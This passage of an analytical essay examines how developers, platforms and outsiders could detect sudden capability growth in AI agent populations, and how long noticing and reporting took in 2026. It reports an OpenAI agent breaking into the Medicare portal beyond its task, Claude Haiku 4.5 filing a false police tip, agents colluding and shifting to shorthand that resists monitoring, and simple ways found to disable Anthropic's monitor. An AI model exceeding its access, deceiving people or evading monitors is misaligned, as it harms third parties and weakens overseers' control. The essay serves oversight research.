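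Watching many measures at once multiplies false alarms in the same way. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one will go off on 64 percent of days. Reducing each measure's chance to 0.25 percent lowers that to about 5 percent of days, but the stricter thresholds also delay the detection of real changes. In the earlier example of a script whose use grew from 2 to 54 times a day, raising the threshold from 16 uses to 20 would move the alarm from day 5 to day 6.

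### Warning signs before a sudden change

Ideally, an observer would see a change coming before the ability exists. Researchers who study tipping points, where a small push can move a system into a different state, have proposed two general warning signs. As a system nears the tipping point, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, and its measurements vary more because the effects of those disturbances pile up.

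Suppose at each step a measurement's distance from its normal value shrinks to a fraction *a* of what it was, and a random shock with variance 1 is added. The measurement's variance is then 1 / (1 − *a*²). When *a* is 0.5, the variance is 1.3 and a disturbance halves in one step. When *a* is 0.9, the variance is 5.3 and halving takes between six and seven steps.

Ecologists have seen both signs in laboratory yeast populations nearing collapse. But those populations were failing under worsening conditions, which is a different kind of change from gaining an ability.

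Evidence from evolving digital populations is thin. None of the experiments described so far measured recovery time or variance before a new ability appeared. Researchers who looked for other signs, such as shifts in fitness or general activity, mostly found none that were reliable.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little warning from the two signs. They appear when the existing state is becoming less stable. Tierra's population was vulnerable to parasites from the start, and one flipped bit was enough to produce the first, so there was no reason to expect the hosts to recover more slowly from a disturbance beforehand.

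The signs may be more useful for a behavior that keeps appearing and dying out, such as collusion when too few agents take part. Suppose each agent that picks up the behavior passes it on to an average of *R* others. If *R* is below 1, the behavior eventually dies out, after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) agents, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. An operator who saw short-lived behaviors reaching more and more agents could suspect that *R* was approaching 1, above which a behavior can spread through the population. Epidemiologists use this reasoning for outbreaks, but using it to monitor AI agents is only a proposal.

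Detecting any of these signs requires many measurements. Shao and colleagues had only about half a dozen test results from their customer service agent before its behavior collapsed, far too few to reveal a trend in variance. Developers acknowledge that there may be little warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

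### Who can see a population

The developer of a model can usually see the most, because it can keep full transcripts of its own tests, including the model's written reasoning, and compare thousands of runs. It may still fail to notice something in its own systems for a long time. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

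A customer who runs agents can see the agents' files and tool use and whether the work gets done, but generally not the model's inner workings or other customers' agents. If the same new ability appears in one agent at each of 50 companies, each company sees a single odd event. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that companies share such observations, so that all of them learn of a capability seen in one deployment.

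A platform operator is better placed to notice changes in groups of agents. A company that runs a marketplace for other firms' agents can record which agents influence which and look for places where capability is becoming concentrated. But it sees only what passes through the platform.

On the open internet, nobody has even that view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, points out that no platform sits between the participants there. By default, there is nowhere to monitor them all from and nobody to maintain the monitoring. Organizations could voluntarily pool their partial data, but the methods are at an early stage and nobody has decided who would run them.

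Sampling is also harder there because accounts are not independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Many accounts in a sample of 50 might belong to the same person and run the same software, in which case the sample would reveal much less than the formula implies. Agents may also drift from ordinary language toward shorthand, which would make their messages harder to monitor even for someone who could collect them.

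### What outsiders can learn from public traces

People with no access to a developer or platform can still examine public evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that an independent international body use public evidence to look for AI systems operating outside human control. The paper draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, and rates 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they could reveal.

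Two traces rated high on both counts. One was user-published conversations in which an AI system behaves deceptively or ignores instructions, and the other was work out of proportion to the task, such as very sophisticated methods applied to a trivial goal. Activity that goes on for days at an inhuman pace rated low in value because it is easy to mimic.

Bollinger and colleagues call network traffic to the companies that run large models the most reliable structural point for detection, because every reasoning step of an advanced agent has to pass through one of a small number of cloud providers. But they rate the feasibility of monitoring it as only medium, and they acknowledge that the companies able to see this traffic are not the ones now watching for safety problems. This traffic would probably have shown little in July, when OpenAI's agents were using OpenAI's own models.

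Outsiders can still notice a change from traces that agents leave in public. Someone who had found the wiki that OpenAI's agents used in June could have seen agents exchanging answers, though perhaps not whose agents they were.

Bollinger and colleagues say that public evidence cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has validated their methods against confirmed cases. There is also less public evidence when people run agents on their own machines. Such evidence is better suited to showing that something deserves investigation than to establishing when it first appeared.

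They also warn that people check agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful. In the sampling formula, *s* may fall just as the population becomes more capable.

### Noticing and reporting in 2026

When agents affect someone else's systems, the people affected have to wait for the developer to notice, which ends the detection lag, and then to tell them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives enough dates to separate these two delays in the case of the Australian Medicare portal.

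OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The incident shows how long an unexpected act can go unnoticed, although a single act by one agent does not show capability growth.

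OpenAI's security team had recorded the June breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. The review followed the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), so a separate incident led OpenAI to find the breach.

On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared preliminary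 findings sooner.

Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but the two months cover both steps, so we can't tell from that figure which took longer.

| Incident | Date of the incident | Developer noticed | Affected party heard | Delay in noticing | Delay in reporting |
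|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in during Claude's tests | January | August | By September 9 | About seven months | Under six weeks |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | July | No separate date | About two months later | Included in the two months | Included in the two months |

In the two cases with separate dates for noticing and reporting, noticing took longer. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review led to the discovery before the reviewers saw the material.

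These delays are much longer than an ability can take to spread. If one agent in 1,000 gained an ability on the day of the Medicare breach, and the number of agents with it doubled faster than about every five and a half days, at least half the population would have it 54 days later. The July agents went from one message to a board with 53 members in three hours.

Faster reporting would not help the developer notice a change sooner, but it could help others notice similar behavior in their own agents. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary process for tracking and disclosing such behavior. OpenAI published six reports at the same time on behavior from the previous six months.

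### METR's judgment of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic monitors its own agents continuously, which should help it notice a change sooner. According to a summary of its August risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the agents' text reaches an automated monitor. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. The monitoring does not cover every use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable it. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

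If half of all activity is monitored at random, an act that happens ten times has a 99.9 percent chance of being monitored at least once. But coverage is unlikely to be random. If all ten acts involve the same unmonitored tool, the monitor will miss them all.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker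 than the public evidence suggested.

If the main protection is that models cannot yet do much harm, someone has to notice when unplanned growth makes them able to. METR doubted the system that would have to reveal that change.

The October review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. In such a case, the public can read METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

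Outside reviews are also intermittent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only for a four-week period. An ability that appeared the day after that period ended could have been noticed only by the companies themselves or in the next review.

Even when a threshold is chosen in advance, it may not be clear promptly whether it has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR published that view on November 5, 113 days later.
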